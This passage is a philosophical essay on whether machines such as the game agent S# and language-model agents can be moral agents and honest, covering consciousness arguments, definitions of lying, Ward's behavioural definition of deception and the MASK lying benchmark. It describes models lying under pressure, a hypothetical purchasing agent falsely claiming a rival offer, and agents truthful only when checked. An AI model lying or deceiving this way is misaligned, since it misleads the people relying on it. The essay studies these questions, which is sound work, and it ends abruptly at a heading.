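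S# is closer to being an explicit agent than a cash machine is. It calculates which bargain is most equal, and its messages refer to how fair an outcome is. However, it never settles for a bargain because it is fair, whereas an explicit agent sometimes would.

Language-model agents are better candidates. Moor proposed testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions and comparing its answers with those of good human judges. In 2009 he called explicit ethical agents futuristic, but today's models can give justifications that many readers find persuasive. His test is less reliable than he expected, though, because of the facsimile problem, which is that a good justification may have had nothing to do with the decision.

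Semler objects that the first three of Moor's classes contain only increasingly sophisticated systems, not moral agents. She thinks a machine without mental states cannot be a moral agent, however well it behaves. Moor could reply that he recommended the explicit class as a target for engineers and left metaphysical questions for the fourth class. That seems fair, but it means that his classes sort machines by what they can do, and we cannot use them to determine whether any machine does right or wrong.

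### Three arguments that a mind is necessary

Kenneth Himma argued in 2009 that the standard accounts of moral agency all presuppose consciousness. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, summarise his view, which gives the following argument when applied to S#:

1. A moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and to know, at least roughly, what morality requires.
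2. Only a conscious being can do these things.
3. S# is not conscious.
4. Therefore, S# is not a moral agent.

Floridi and Sanders reject the first premise. Moor rejects the second, arguing that a chess program plays well without being conscious. He thinks a machine only needs to get the necessary information and process it acceptably. The comparison works better for deliberation than for moral knowledge. Understanding why cruelty matters is a large part of what we call knowing that it is wrong, but a chess program can play well without any idea of why winning matters.

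Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise about S#, but it is less certain for language models. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, cites a survey that found no obvious technical barrier to building systems that satisfy indicators of consciousness drawn from several leading theories. The survey assumed that consciousness consists in performing the right computations, which many philosophers deny, and its finding falls far short of showing that any agent now in use is conscious. Himma's argument therefore counts against the agents of 2026 only to the extent that we can rule out their being conscious.

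Deborah Johnson's argument, from her 2006 paper *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, relies on intention:

1. Behaviour is a moral agent's action only if it comes from that agent's own intention to act.
2. Whatever a computer system aims at, it aims at because of the people who designed it and use it.
3. An aim borrowed from others in this way is not the system's own intention.
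4. Therefore, a computer system is not a moral agent.

Johnson still calls computer systems moral entities, because the intentions people put into them help determine what happens. Stenseke describes a case that fits her view well, in which programmers who want to minimise harm write code that makes a driverless car swerve towards one pedestrian to avoid two. The car carries out a moral decision that its programmers made before it left the factory.

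The honesty of S# is like this, since its designers decided that its words should match its moves. Its loyalty is harder to place, because the designers did not program S# to be loyal and found out how loyal it was by watching it play. Johnson can reply that the designers wanted a program that would score well with many partners, and that S# only found a means to that end.

Her opponents can reject the third premise. A nurse may have learned to care about patients from her parents and teachers, yet the intention she acts on is her own. An aim can therefore come from someone else and still belong to the person who now has it. Whether programming or training could give a machine aims of its own in the same way is a separate question.

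The agents of 2026 also give some reason to doubt the second premise. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a better price from a supplier, and the agent falsely tells the supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. Neither the user nor the developer intended a false claim. This does not show that the agent intended it, since nobody intends a brake failure either. But the false claim, unlike a brake failure, serves the user's purpose. That is some reason to think that the agent's own processing selected the claim as a means, even if the goal came from the user.

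Carissa Véliz argued in 2021 that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that functions exactly as a person does but feels nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons.
2. Nothing can respond to moral reasons without some sense of what pleasure and pain are like.
3. Algorithms feel neither pleasure nor pain.
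4. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz thinks an agent needs only some experience of pleasure and pain, not of every kind of suffering it might cause, to imagine what its actions will do to others and care about the result. S# expresses pleasure when its punishments work, but nothing in it corresponds to what losing is like for its partner. A language model can describe grief in detail, but if it feels nothing, Véliz would say that its fluency makes it a more convincing zombie. Her argument applies to the newest agents as well as to S# if its third premise is true of them. Her critics focus on the second premise.

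### Moral understanding without consciousness

One of those critics, Semler, wrote her thesis under Véliz's supervision. Her *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that a being with no inner experience could still be a moral agent. She requires more of a moral agent than Floridi and Sanders do. It must be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality.

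She thinks a moral agent can do without phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as pain. She does require access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available to other mental processes such as reasoning and memory. S# has a crude counterpart of this, since its messages and moves share a plan. Crandall and colleagues' remark that S# voices a "stream of consciousness" is less far-fetched if it refers to access consciousness, though S# would still need much more to count as having a mind.

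The first of the four capacities, intentional action, requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler argues that these often have no feeling attached. A woman who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. For beings with feelings, moral concepts may include those feelings, as the concept of pain does. But a person can also think about pain without relying on how it feels. They can know how it affects what people do, that others want to avoid it, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know one's obligations.

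In Semler's account, responding to moral reasons has three parts. If the short way home would injure a bystander and the long way would not, a walker has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the short way, and be able to change route because of it. None of this obviously requires feeling sympathy. Moral understanding requires more, since someone might do all three by following a rulebook. Semler adopts a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following an explanation of why something is so, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case.

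Véliz's supporters can ask whether a being that has never felt anything could really understand why harm matters. Semler replies that having felt ordinary sadness does not entitle someone to say that they understand depression, and that people understand that it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what its pain is like. She concludes that understanding in such cases does not come from our own experience.

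The examples do not quite establish this. Everyone in them has felt something, as Semler admits, and a person thinking about an octopus may be relying on the knowledge that pain of any kind is awful. Ordinary sadness is not enough to understand depression, but it may still be necessary. Semler makes a better point when she asks what a single stubbed toe would add if a being already knew that pain is bad, could explain why, and changed its plans to prevent it. Véliz can say that it would give the being a reason to care, but Semler replies that a being could want others to be well off without feeling anything about it. The disagreement then depends on whether a desire that nobody feels can amount to caring. Semler says that her argument is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

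Even if Semler is right, S# would not qualify as a moral agent. It can label a payoff as fair or unfair, but it cannot apply the idea outside a game. A being that really has a concept can combine it freely with others. S# also never treats its partner's loss as a reason to stop, and it can neither follow nor give an explanation of why betrayal is wrong. Himma, Véliz and Semler therefore all have grounds to deny that S# is a moral agent, although they disagree about consciousness. Giving S# feelings would not make it a moral agent on Semler's view unless it also acquired the other capacities.

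Language-model agents are a harder case because they can at least appear to exercise the abilities Hills describes in conversation. A model can explain why the false claim to the supplier was wrong and apply the explanation to a false reference for a tenant. Judged by Semler's article alone, these agents might seem fairly close to moral agency.

### Whether current systems act at all

Semler herself does not draw that conclusion. In her thesis, submitted in January 2025, she argues that existing AI systems have no mental states and so are not even agents in the required sense. She tests them against two theories of mental states. On the first, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does. On the second, it has them if it contains the right kind of internal representations. She finds that large language models and systems trained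 by reward meet neither condition.

The first half of that verdict looks less secure for the agents of 2026. A user who wants to know what the purchasing agent will do next will get far more practical help from asking what it is trying to achieve and what it has found out so far than from facts about its training and code. This way of talking is harder to replace for a language model than for a thermostat, which an opponent might raise as a counterexample. A short description of how a thermostat works can easily take its place, but nobody has such a description of a language model. The second half depends on what goes on inside these models, and researchers still disagree about whether they have anything like beliefs.

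Formosa and colleagues reach the same conclusion using Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, which they interpret much more strictly. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to stay alive. Current AI, they argue, pursues objectives that people have set for it in advance and has no aims of its own. A language model also answers prompts without learning from what happens to it. Under this stricter interpretation, the criteria by which S# counted as a moral agent exclude every existing machine.

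Much here depends on the phrase "of its own", which brings back the difficulty with borrowed intentions. The bacterium got its goal of survival from evolution rather than by choosing it. Formosa and colleagues would presumably say that survival is still the bacterium's own concern, because it dies if it fails. This does distinguish it from S#, which has nothing at stake when it loses points. But the difference seems to matter more to whether a thing has interests than to whether it can wrong somebody, which no bacterium can do.

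Formosa and colleagues' remark about learning also fits chatbots better than today's agents, which observe the results of their actions and revise their plans. Some agents can keep notes from one task to the next. These abilities don't give agents aims of their own, so Formosa and colleagues could keep their conclusion, but they would have to base it almost entirely on agents' lack of such aims.

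Formosa and colleagues allow that future machines could have a limited moral agency without consciousness. They suggest that the most promising design is a hybrid in which a system learns from examples while moral principles filter what it learns. Some current agents already have part of this design. Stenseke describes a training method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model's answers to harmful prompts are criticised using a written list of principles, and the criticism is then used to revise the model's behaviour. Formosa and colleagues would also want to see such a system weigh competing principles well across many unfamiliar situations. They add that apparent deliberation may be sophisticated pattern matching.

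Semler therefore agrees with Formosa and colleagues about the present and about what is possible in principle, but they should change their minds on different evidence. Semler should change hers given strong evidence that an agent has beliefs and intentions and uses moral concepts competently, while Formosa and colleagues would need evidence that an agent sets and revises its own goals. An agent that carried out other people's instructions with great moral intelligence might meet Semler's standard but not theirs.

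### Praise and blame

If S# is not a moral agent, Crandall's praise for its honesty belongs to his own team, just as praise for an honest set of scales belongs to whoever made them. Any blame for the way it bullies weak partners belongs to the team too. If S# is a moral agent, whether it can do wrong and whether it deserves blame are still separate questions, because a being may be able to do wrong without deserving blame for it.

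Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate moral agency from responsibility. Their example, as Semler reports it, is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. They regard him as the source of an evil for which he was not responsible. Semler thinks the example is poorly chosen, since Oedipus plausibly had the capacity for responsibility, but she builds a similar distinction into her theory. A deontic moral agent can act wrongly, which requires intentional action and moral concepts. A responsible moral agent can also deserve blame, which further requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. For example, a child who punches a classmate has done something wrong, but people do not hold her to account as they would an adult.

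Because of this distinction, granting machines a little moral agency can make it harder to hold anyone to account than granting them none. If the purchasing agent that made the false claim to the supplier is a mere tool, nobody has lied, and the supplier's complaint is against the people who built it carelessly or deployed it without supervision. If it is a deontic agent but not a responsible one, it has wronged the supplier but cannot deserve blame for it. The developer and the user may be at fault for what they did beforehand, but neither of them told the lie. Semler calls this a genuine responsibility gap.

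That alone is not a good reason to deny that machines are agents, since a theory can be true even if its consequences are inconvenient. The gap may also matter less in practice than in theory. A court can make a developer pay for damage without showing that the developer lied, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for damage the dog does.

Blaming the machine itself seems odd, and Himma took the oddness of praising or resenting something without conscious states as evidence that it is not a moral agent. Stenseke considers a related explanation, that a driverless car cannot recognise people's reactions to it in the right way. S# does respond to how it is treated, to a limited extent, since a partner who retaliates can bring it to accept a fairer bargain. If blame were only a way to change behaviour, S# would be a suitable target, but a dog would be too. People who blame someone usually also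 want that person to see what they did. A language-model agent can say that it sees what it did, and can behave better for the rest of the conversation, but the parties disagree about whether it understands what it is admitting.

Semler accepts that some reactions would be out of place even with a machine that fully met her conditions. For example, it would be pointless to praise it to make it happy. But she argues that it could still be praiseworthy if it helped a stranger because helping was right. Formosa and colleagues add that such a machine might have duties to us while we had none to it, because they think only conscious beings can be wronged.

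Whether a moral agent needs a mind also affects which decisions people should delegate to machines. Moor suggests that a machine might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than the officials did. Semler holds that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to systems that are not moral agents, even if they decide reliably, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. Her worry is serious when someone is entitled to an answer from a person, as a prisoner is at sentencing, but it seems much weaker when the decision is how to get water to people stranded by a flood.

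### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours supposedly relied on his daily walk to set their clocks. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Someone who trusts a friend with a secret can be betrayed as well as disappointed.

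A person who plays S# can rely on it to do what it announces, at least until it changes experts, and anyone can read the code to see why. That makes it more dependable within a game than many people are. But people who trust someone usually also expect that person to give some weight to their dependence, and a player's dependence has no effect on what S# does. If S# broke a plan and the player then learned it was a program, the player might reasonably stop feeling betrayed and start asking how it worked. Any trust would then belong with Crandall and his colleagues, since they could have been careless or deceitful.

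Those who think moral agency requires consciousness will deny that any machine without consciousness is a moral agent. On Semler's view, trust could be appropriate towards an unconscious machine if it treated people's dependence on it as a reason. A language-model agent can mention that someone is depending on it. Researchers can test whether this dependence affects what the agent does, for example by having it make a promise to a person who would be harmed if it broke the promise, then making the promise conflict with the agent's other goals.

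Nobody can tell from a language model's code what it will do, so users of these agents have to rely on the agents' record. Until that record covers a wide range of cases, users are in a worse position than the partners of S#. A record is least informative in new situations, which are also where people most want a partner they can trust.

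## What honesty requires, and whether machines meet it

A record of honest conduct would have to contain different things depending on what people mean by honesty. Suppose Priya is selling her car to Tom. She tells him that the brakes are new. She believes this because her garage charged her for new ones, but the mechanic never fitted them. She adds that she drives the car to work every day. This is true, but she works around the corner and hopes Tom will conclude that the car copes well with long journeys. Finally, she promises to hold the car for him until Friday. She means it at the time, but on Thursday someone else offers her more and she sells it to them.

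People use "honest" for four things: saying what is true, saying what one believes, not misleading, and keeping one's word. Priya always says what she believes, but her remark about the brakes is inaccurate, her remark about driving to work is misleading, and she doesn't keep her word. Still, hardly anyone would call her dishonest about the brakes, and opinions would probably differ about the sale.

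The S# study by Crandall and colleagues measured only whether players kept their word. It could have measured little else, because the messages were fixed and the payoffs were open, so players had almost nothing to be dishonest about except what they would do next. Someone who kept every commitment in these games might still lie about his age or falsify his expenses.

### When a broken promise is a lie

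A player can also break his word without having been insincere, so the broken proposals that Crandall counted may not all have been lies. In the experiments, neither player could read the other's message until both had sent one. A player might sincerely propose that both cooperate, then read that his partner intends to take the larger share, and defect to protect himself.

In *Lying by promising*, Marsili (2016) holds that a promise is a lie only if the speaker doesn't intend to keep it or believes that he won't. A smoker who promises to quit may therefore be lying even if he intends to quit, because he expects to fail as he did last time. Marsili argues that nobody can promise to pay without also asserting that he will pay, and that this assertion can be a lie. He is replying to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who at first denied that any promise could be a lie, on the grounds that someone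 who says "I promise to pay you" is indeed promising, whatever he means to do later, and so hasn't said anything false. Orders differ from promises because someone who orders a colleague to clean the kitchen makes no claim about what will happen.

On Marsili's account, the study's measure can both understate and overstate honesty. It counts the self-protecting player against human honesty, although he didn't lie. It would also miss the lie of a player who announced cooperation while planning to defect, then lost his nerve and cooperated. Researchers could separate these cases by privately asking players what they intended to do, after the messages and before the moves.

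When S# announces a plan, it is following that plan at the time. So if a program can be sincere at all, S# is sincere even when it later breaks its word by dropping the plan.

### The definition of lying and its disputed parts

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. Philosophers have challenged nearly every part of this definition.

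Philosophers disagree about whether a lie has to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding. He names the cemetery, thinking his comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find the man in the cemetery. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true. Those who think a lie must be false would say he only tried to lie. Szutta defends the traditional definition in *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?*, arguing that "lying" is a moral term that applies mainly to what a person wills and only secondarily to what results. This seems right if the question is about character, because the prisoner's honesty can't depend on where his comrade happened to be.

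Another dispute is about how firmly a liar must disbelieve what he says. Suppose a shop assistant has no idea whether a coat is waterproof but tells a customer that it is. He doesn't believe that his statement is false, so on the traditional definition he hasn't lied. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin says that people lie when they assert something without qualification and have no view about whether it is true. This case matters for language models because they often answer questions they have no information about.

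Many philosophers also deny that lying requires an intention to deceive. Their usual example is a frightened witness who gives false testimony so that the defendant's friends will leave him alone. He doesn't expect or want anyone in court to believe him, but it is natural to say that he lied under oath.

Honesty requires more than avoiding lies, whatever the right definition of lying is. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but doesn't mention that she had a date with him last night. Her answer is true and she believes it, so it isn't a lie on most definitions, but people wouldn't normally call it honest.

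Some definitions add that a liar must betray the listener's trust. Charles Fried thinks that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true, so a liar breaks a promise in the act of making it. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan conclude that nobody can lie to a person who has no right to expect the truth, such as a robber asking where the money is. A player in the S# experiments could similarly argue that a false announcement was only a bluff, as in poker, because everyone knew that the messages bound nobody. This excuse is weaker here than in poker, where nobody takes a bet as a sincere report of someone's cards. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in the experiments, which they could hardly have done if the players had not believed many of them.

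### Honesty as a virtue

Christian Miller, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, looks for what the kinds of dishonesty have in common. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2022), he lists lying, cheating, stealing, promise-breaking, misleading, hypocrisy, self-deception and bullshitting. He concludes that an honest person doesn't intentionally distort the facts as she sees them. In *Can We Be Honest?*, an interview in Miller's Book Review, he gives the example of someone who claims to be a chess grandmaster and knows that he is not.

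On this account Priya is honest about the brakes and dishonest about her drive to work. The broken promise fits less easily. She distorted nothing when she made it, and on Thursday she sold the car without telling Tom anything. Miller includes promise-breaking on his list, so he has to find a distortion somewhere. Actions can arguably express claims too. In *Honesty and the Truth*, Dougherty (2024) gives the example of a cashier who, by handing over a certain amount of change, expresses that this is what the customer is due. But it is hard to see what false claim Priya expresses by selling her car to someone else. If she expresses none, breaking a sincere promise may be a failure of reliability or fairness, and in that case the S# study measured a good trait that isn't quite honesty.

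Miller's account of the virtue also has a condition about motive. Orbiter's *The Neglected Virtue*, which defines honesty the same way, gives the example of people who tell the truth because they want to keep their relationships strong. Philosophers have written little about which motive makes someone honest. In a proposal on The Honesty Project's *Philosophy of Honesty Projects*, Sungwoo Um of Seoul National University suggests that it is respect for other people's right not to be deceived. That would explain why Kant's shopkeeper falls short of honesty, since his concern is for his trade and would be the same if his customers had no such right.

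Dougherty thinks that Miller's definition leaves something out, because it concerns only the facts as the speaker sees them. He argues as follows:

1. An honest act by its nature aims at expressing the truth.
2. If things of some kind aim at something by nature, the ideal examples of that kind achieve it.
3. Therefore, an ideally honest act expresses the truth.

He models the second premise on belief. A false belief is still a belief, but it doesn't serve the purpose of belief. He reasons the same way about character and concludes that an ideally honest person must reliably say what is true, at the right time and to the right people. He points out that people value honesty mainly because it lets them learn about the world, and only partly because it lets them learn what is in other people's minds.

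To the objection that honest acts aim only at expressing what the speaker believes, Dougherty replies that believing something is believing that it is true, so a speaker can't aim to express her beliefs without also aiming at the truth. That seems correct, but it leaves the second premise open to doubt. Suppose two doctors each tell a patient frankly what they think is wrong, but one relies on a textbook that is 20 years out of date. She is certainly the worse doctor, but it sounds odd to call her less honest, even by an ideal standard. It is more natural to say that a good informant needs knowledge as well as honesty. Dougherty can answer that she is completely honest, in the sense of being as honest as she could be, and only falls short of the ideal. The disagreement may then be partly about a word, but it matters for machines, because a model that simply learned more facts would come closer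 to Dougherty's ideal without coming any closer to Miller's.

### Honest, or unable to lie

Taken alone, Miller's formula about not distorting the facts would make S# honest, because S# never announces a plan that it isn't following. It would also make a sundial honest, or a baby who hasn't lied yet. Dougherty excludes such cases by requiring the speaker to intend to express the truth, and Miller excludes them by requiring good motives.

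An honest agent doesn't have to feel tempted to lie. Someone who is late because she overslept may say so without ever thinking of blaming the train, and she seems more honest than someone who considers that excuse and rejects it. But she would still recognise a false excuse and turn it down if a colleague suggested one. S# has no way to recognise a false announcement, or to reject one that a programmer inserted. It therefore seems more accurate to say that S# is unable to lie within the game than to call it honest.

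Organisations may be a middle case, since people call some governments and companies honest while doubting that they have minds of their own. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, in another proposal on the Honesty Project's page, plans to argue that an organisation's honesty consists of more than the honesty of its members. Part of it may lie in procedures. An honest company could publish false accounts, but it has auditors who would stop it and a habit of correcting its mistakes. A machine could have something like this kind of honesty without having motives, but it would first need to be able to say something false.

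### Defining deception by behaviour

Language models can say false things, so it is more meaningful to ask whether they are honest. To study this, researchers need a definition of deception that doesn't assume a human mind. Francis Rhys Ward, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and colleagues developed one in 2023, based entirely on how agents would behave if their circumstances were different. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a small game.

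A signaller is strong with a probability of 90% and otherwise weak. It knows which it is, and its opponent, the target, does not. The signaller either defends its position or retreats. The target sees this and decides whether to attack, which pays only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if nobody attacks it, and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. Since a retreat suggests weakness, the target attacks only when it sees one. A weak signaller then faces these payoffs:

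| | Target attacks if it sees a retreat | Target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Retreat** | 1 | 3 |
| **Defend** | 2 | 2 |

It therefore defends, and the target leaves it alone. Whether this is deception depends on three definitions:

- An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. The target believes that the signaller is strong, because it holds back and would have attacked if it had seen the weakness.
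- An agent intends a result if the result is its reason for choosing one course over another, so that it would be content with the other course if the result were certain anyway. The weak signaller intends to prevent an attack. If the target never attacked, it would retreat and collect 3 points.
- An agent deceives another if it intentionally influences the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and it doesn't share that belief.

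The weak signaller meets all the conditions for deception. But a signaller that always defends would have done the same whether it was strong or weak, so by the definition's test it has no belief about its own strength. This is odd, because a general who defends his walls with a ruined army surely believes that his army is ruined. The signaller still counts as deceptive only because the definition requires that a deceiver not share the false belief, not that he hold the true one. In this respect, Ward's deceiver resembles Shiffrin's careless speaker.

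Sahbane and colleagues also tried two ways of training a signaller not to deceive. The first, which is much like making it unable to lie, trains the signaller as if its move had no effect on the target. In the game above, it then has no reason to pretend and learns to retreat when weak. In a second game, the signaller could score only by telling the target which of three numbers to bet on, and occasionally it could gain more by naming the wrong one. Trained this way, it learned nothing, because the method removed its reason to inform as well as its reason to deceive. The second method, shielding, is more like a safeguard against lying. It tests every new policy against the definition and rejects any that would deceive. The shielded signaller learned to report the right number every time.

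Both games are tiny, and the shield works by checking every possible situation, which nobody could do for a language model. But the shielded agent does influence what others believe, and like the company with good auditors, it has a check that stops it from misusing that influence. S# is more like the agent trained to ignore its influence, except that its messages still give others information.

### What the MASK benchmark measures

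*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is the most direct attempt to measure lying in language models. The researchers argue that many honesty tests actually measure accuracy, so a model can appear more honest just because it knows more. They therefore compare what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure.

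MASK contains 1,500 test cases, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a checkable fact, for example whether the American poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) A pressure prompt gives the model some reason to say otherwise. It might ask for a speech by a politician who claims to have almost abolished poverty. The researchers also ask the model about the fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model reads all the replies and records which answer each one gives. The possible results in the poverty case look like this:

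| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | How MASK counts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Above 5%** | Above 5% | Honest, and accurate |
| **Above 5%** | Below 5% | A lie |
| **Below 5%** | Below 5% | Honest, but inaccurate |
| **Below 5%** | Above 5% | A lie, although the statement is true |
| **Inconsistent** | Below 5% | No belief, so no lie |

The row with a true lie shows that Ren and colleagues side with the traditional definition, and would say that Sartre's prisoner lied.

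*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts create a situation where a well-known fact is unwelcome, or give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Others ask it to stand by a falsehood it has already told, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation.

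Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model in their main comparison was openly honest more than 46% of the time, because models that didn't lie often evaded the question. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but they also tended to lie more, with a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and the honesty score. By Dougherty's standard, ideal honesty requires both accuracy and not lying, so the larger models had improved on the first requirement and got worse on the second.

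These models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced them, so the percentages are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The method and the distinction between accuracy and sincerity are more likely to remain useful.

Some of these answers may not be lies. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying requires an intention to make someone believe the false statement, but they say they built this intention into the scenarios and did not check for it separately. If a model writes a false speech because a user asked for one, the user is arguably the liar and the model only the ghostwriter. This excuse is much weaker when the model tells the user something false directly.

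When the researchers added an instruction to be honest, the honesty scores of two small Llama 2 models rose by only 12.2% and 8.8%. One might expect a larger effect if the models had been lying purely because they thought the user wanted it, though small models are also worse at following instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants told a human or a machine agent how to report the results of die rolls for them. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although they had an incentive to obey, and the machine agents complied more often. Those people evidently didn't think that being told to cheat excused it, and it is unclear why it should excuse a machine.

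The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards about what it had said, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its reports agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest. This confirms that GPT-4o could tell which of its statements conflicted with its usual answers. The researchers take it as confirmation that the benchmark detects lying, but a model could find such conflicts in someone else's statements too, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o meant to deceive when it made its own.

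MASK also counts only explicit falsehoods by design, so it misses a good deal of dishonesty. A model that misled someone without stating a falsehood, as Mary did in her answer about Valentino, would pass.

### Belief and indifference to truth

Only something with beliefs can be insincere, and whether language models have beliefs is still disputed, as the disagreement over Semler's account of mental states showed. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and use "belief" to mean a consistent answer given without pressure. In support, they cite research on the internal workings of models, including a model trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal representation of the board. They also found that larger models gave consistent answers more often.

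This is a sensible working definition, but a consistent answer isn't always a sincere one. A press officer can give every journalist the same official line without believing it. A neutral question removes only the pressures the tester has thought of. If a developer had trained a model to give a reassuring answer on some subject, MASK would record that answer as the model's belief and score the model as honest for repeating it.

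DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that language models have no beliefs or intentions, and that their typical fault is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, rather than lying. In Frankfurt's account, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is and says whatever makes the right impression. DeVilling blames a common training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer full and confident answers, he argues, so the model learns to sound sure whether or not it has grounds for its answer. In one of his examples, a model with no clock told a user that it was 3:47 in the afternoon in Tokyo. When the user questioned this, the model apologised and admitted that it couldn't know the time.

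MASK is poorly suited to catching this fault. A model that makes up the time will probably give a different answer whenever it is asked, so the benchmark would record it as having no belief and therefore not lying. On Shiffrin's broader view, the made-up answer would be a lie, if anything without a mind can lie. It would also be a failure of honesty under the definition in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which includes recognising what one doesn't know. DeVilling describes a subtler version of the fault. If a model is 70% sure of each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it states all 50 as plain fact, it misleads anyone who takes it at its word.

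DeVilling goes too far when he says that truth has no influence on this kind of training. People who compare answers mark down the mistakes they notice. The more capable models in MASK also answered over 70% of the neutral questions correctly, which a speaker wholly indifferent to the truth wouldn't do.

But MASK's results don't refute him either. A salesman who doesn't care about the truth may give his brother a car's correct mileage, because he has nothing to gain from a false one, and give a customer whatever figure will sell it. He would look like a liar on MASK. A liar's falsehood, however, depends on what he thinks the truth is. A liar avoids details that the customer could check and explains away worn pedals that suggest a higher mileage, while the bullshitter is careless about both. A researcher could look for this difference by keeping the pressure on a model constant and changing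 what it is told about its listener's evidence. If the model changed its story to fit that evidence, it would be tracking the truth in order to hide it, and so would not be indifferent. Models quite possibly both lie and bullshit, depending on whether they have the relevant information.

### Should machines be honest, or only truthful?

According to MINT's *Book Chapter*, a summary of the chapter "Honest AI", the philosopher N. G. Laskowski thinks that designers should make conversational AI honest and not merely truthful, and he answers objections that Owain Evans and colleagues raised in 2021. Requiring only truthfulness would avoid the dispute over whether machines have beliefs, since anyone can check a statement without settling that question. Laskowski's central claim is that an honest system vindicates people's expectations. This fits his work with Nathan Howard, which explains honesty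 through norms of trust instead of through truth.

Several cases support this view. Mary's answer was truthful but misleading, and a medical chatbot could mislead a patient in the same way by describing a drug's benefits accurately and leaving out a risk. Conversely, a model that repeats an error from a reputable textbook says something untruthful but doesn't let anyone down in the way a liar does. Expectations also explain what is wrong with the invented time in Tokyo, because a user who gets an exact time assumes that the system has checked a clock.

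However, expectations can be mistaken, and companies can influence them. A developer could print a warning under every answer until its users expected very little, and so meet their expectations. Some users expect a chatbot to agree with them, but agreeing just to meet that expectation wouldn't be honest. So the theory needs to say which expectations people are entitled to have, and among the most important would have to be the expectation of being told the truth as far as the speaker knows it. That expectation depends on what the speaker knows, so the theory again requires something like belief.

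### What would count as evidence

Three things people call honesty are fairly easy to test in a machine. Researchers can compare its statements with the facts, compare its promises with what it then does, and check whether it misleads listeners by asking them what they came to believe. Sincerity is harder to test because researchers need evidence of what the machine believes that doesn't come only from what it says.

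An AI agent's actions can provide evidence of what it believes and intends, without anyone having to ask it. For example, a purchasing agent might falsely tell a supplier that a rival has offered a lower price. If the agent believed this, it would presumably take the rival's offer when the supplier refused to lower its price. If it never contacts the rival and pays the supplier's price, it didn't believe what it said. A tester could then rerun the negotiation with the supplier already committed to its lowest price. If the agent no longer mentions a rival, it made the original claim to change the supplier's decision. If the supplier also believed the claim, the agent deceived the supplier in Ward's sense.

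One such case shows that an agent deceives, but showing that it is honest would take many cases in which it had something to gain by deceiving, understood this, and told the truth anyway. Testers would also need to know why it told the truth. Changing one condition at a time could help, for instance by making it clear to the agent that nobody would check. An agent that was truthful only when it expected a check would be like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because it is good for business. If the agent stayed truthful when nobody would check, and corrected a false impression it could have left alone, that would be fairly good evidence that other people's need for the truth has some influence on what it does. Philosophers who think that belief requires consciousness would still not call the agent honest, whatever tests of this kind showed.

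## Where cooperation and moral conduct come apart

Researchers could skip these slow tests if honest agents reliably cooperated more than dishonest ones, but the evidence is mixed. In the S# study, kept promises and loyalty seemed to explain almost all of the gap between people and machines. In other experiments, however, the more honest agent got less cooperation, and in some markets the agents that cooperate best do the most harm.

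### Promise-breakers that win cooperation

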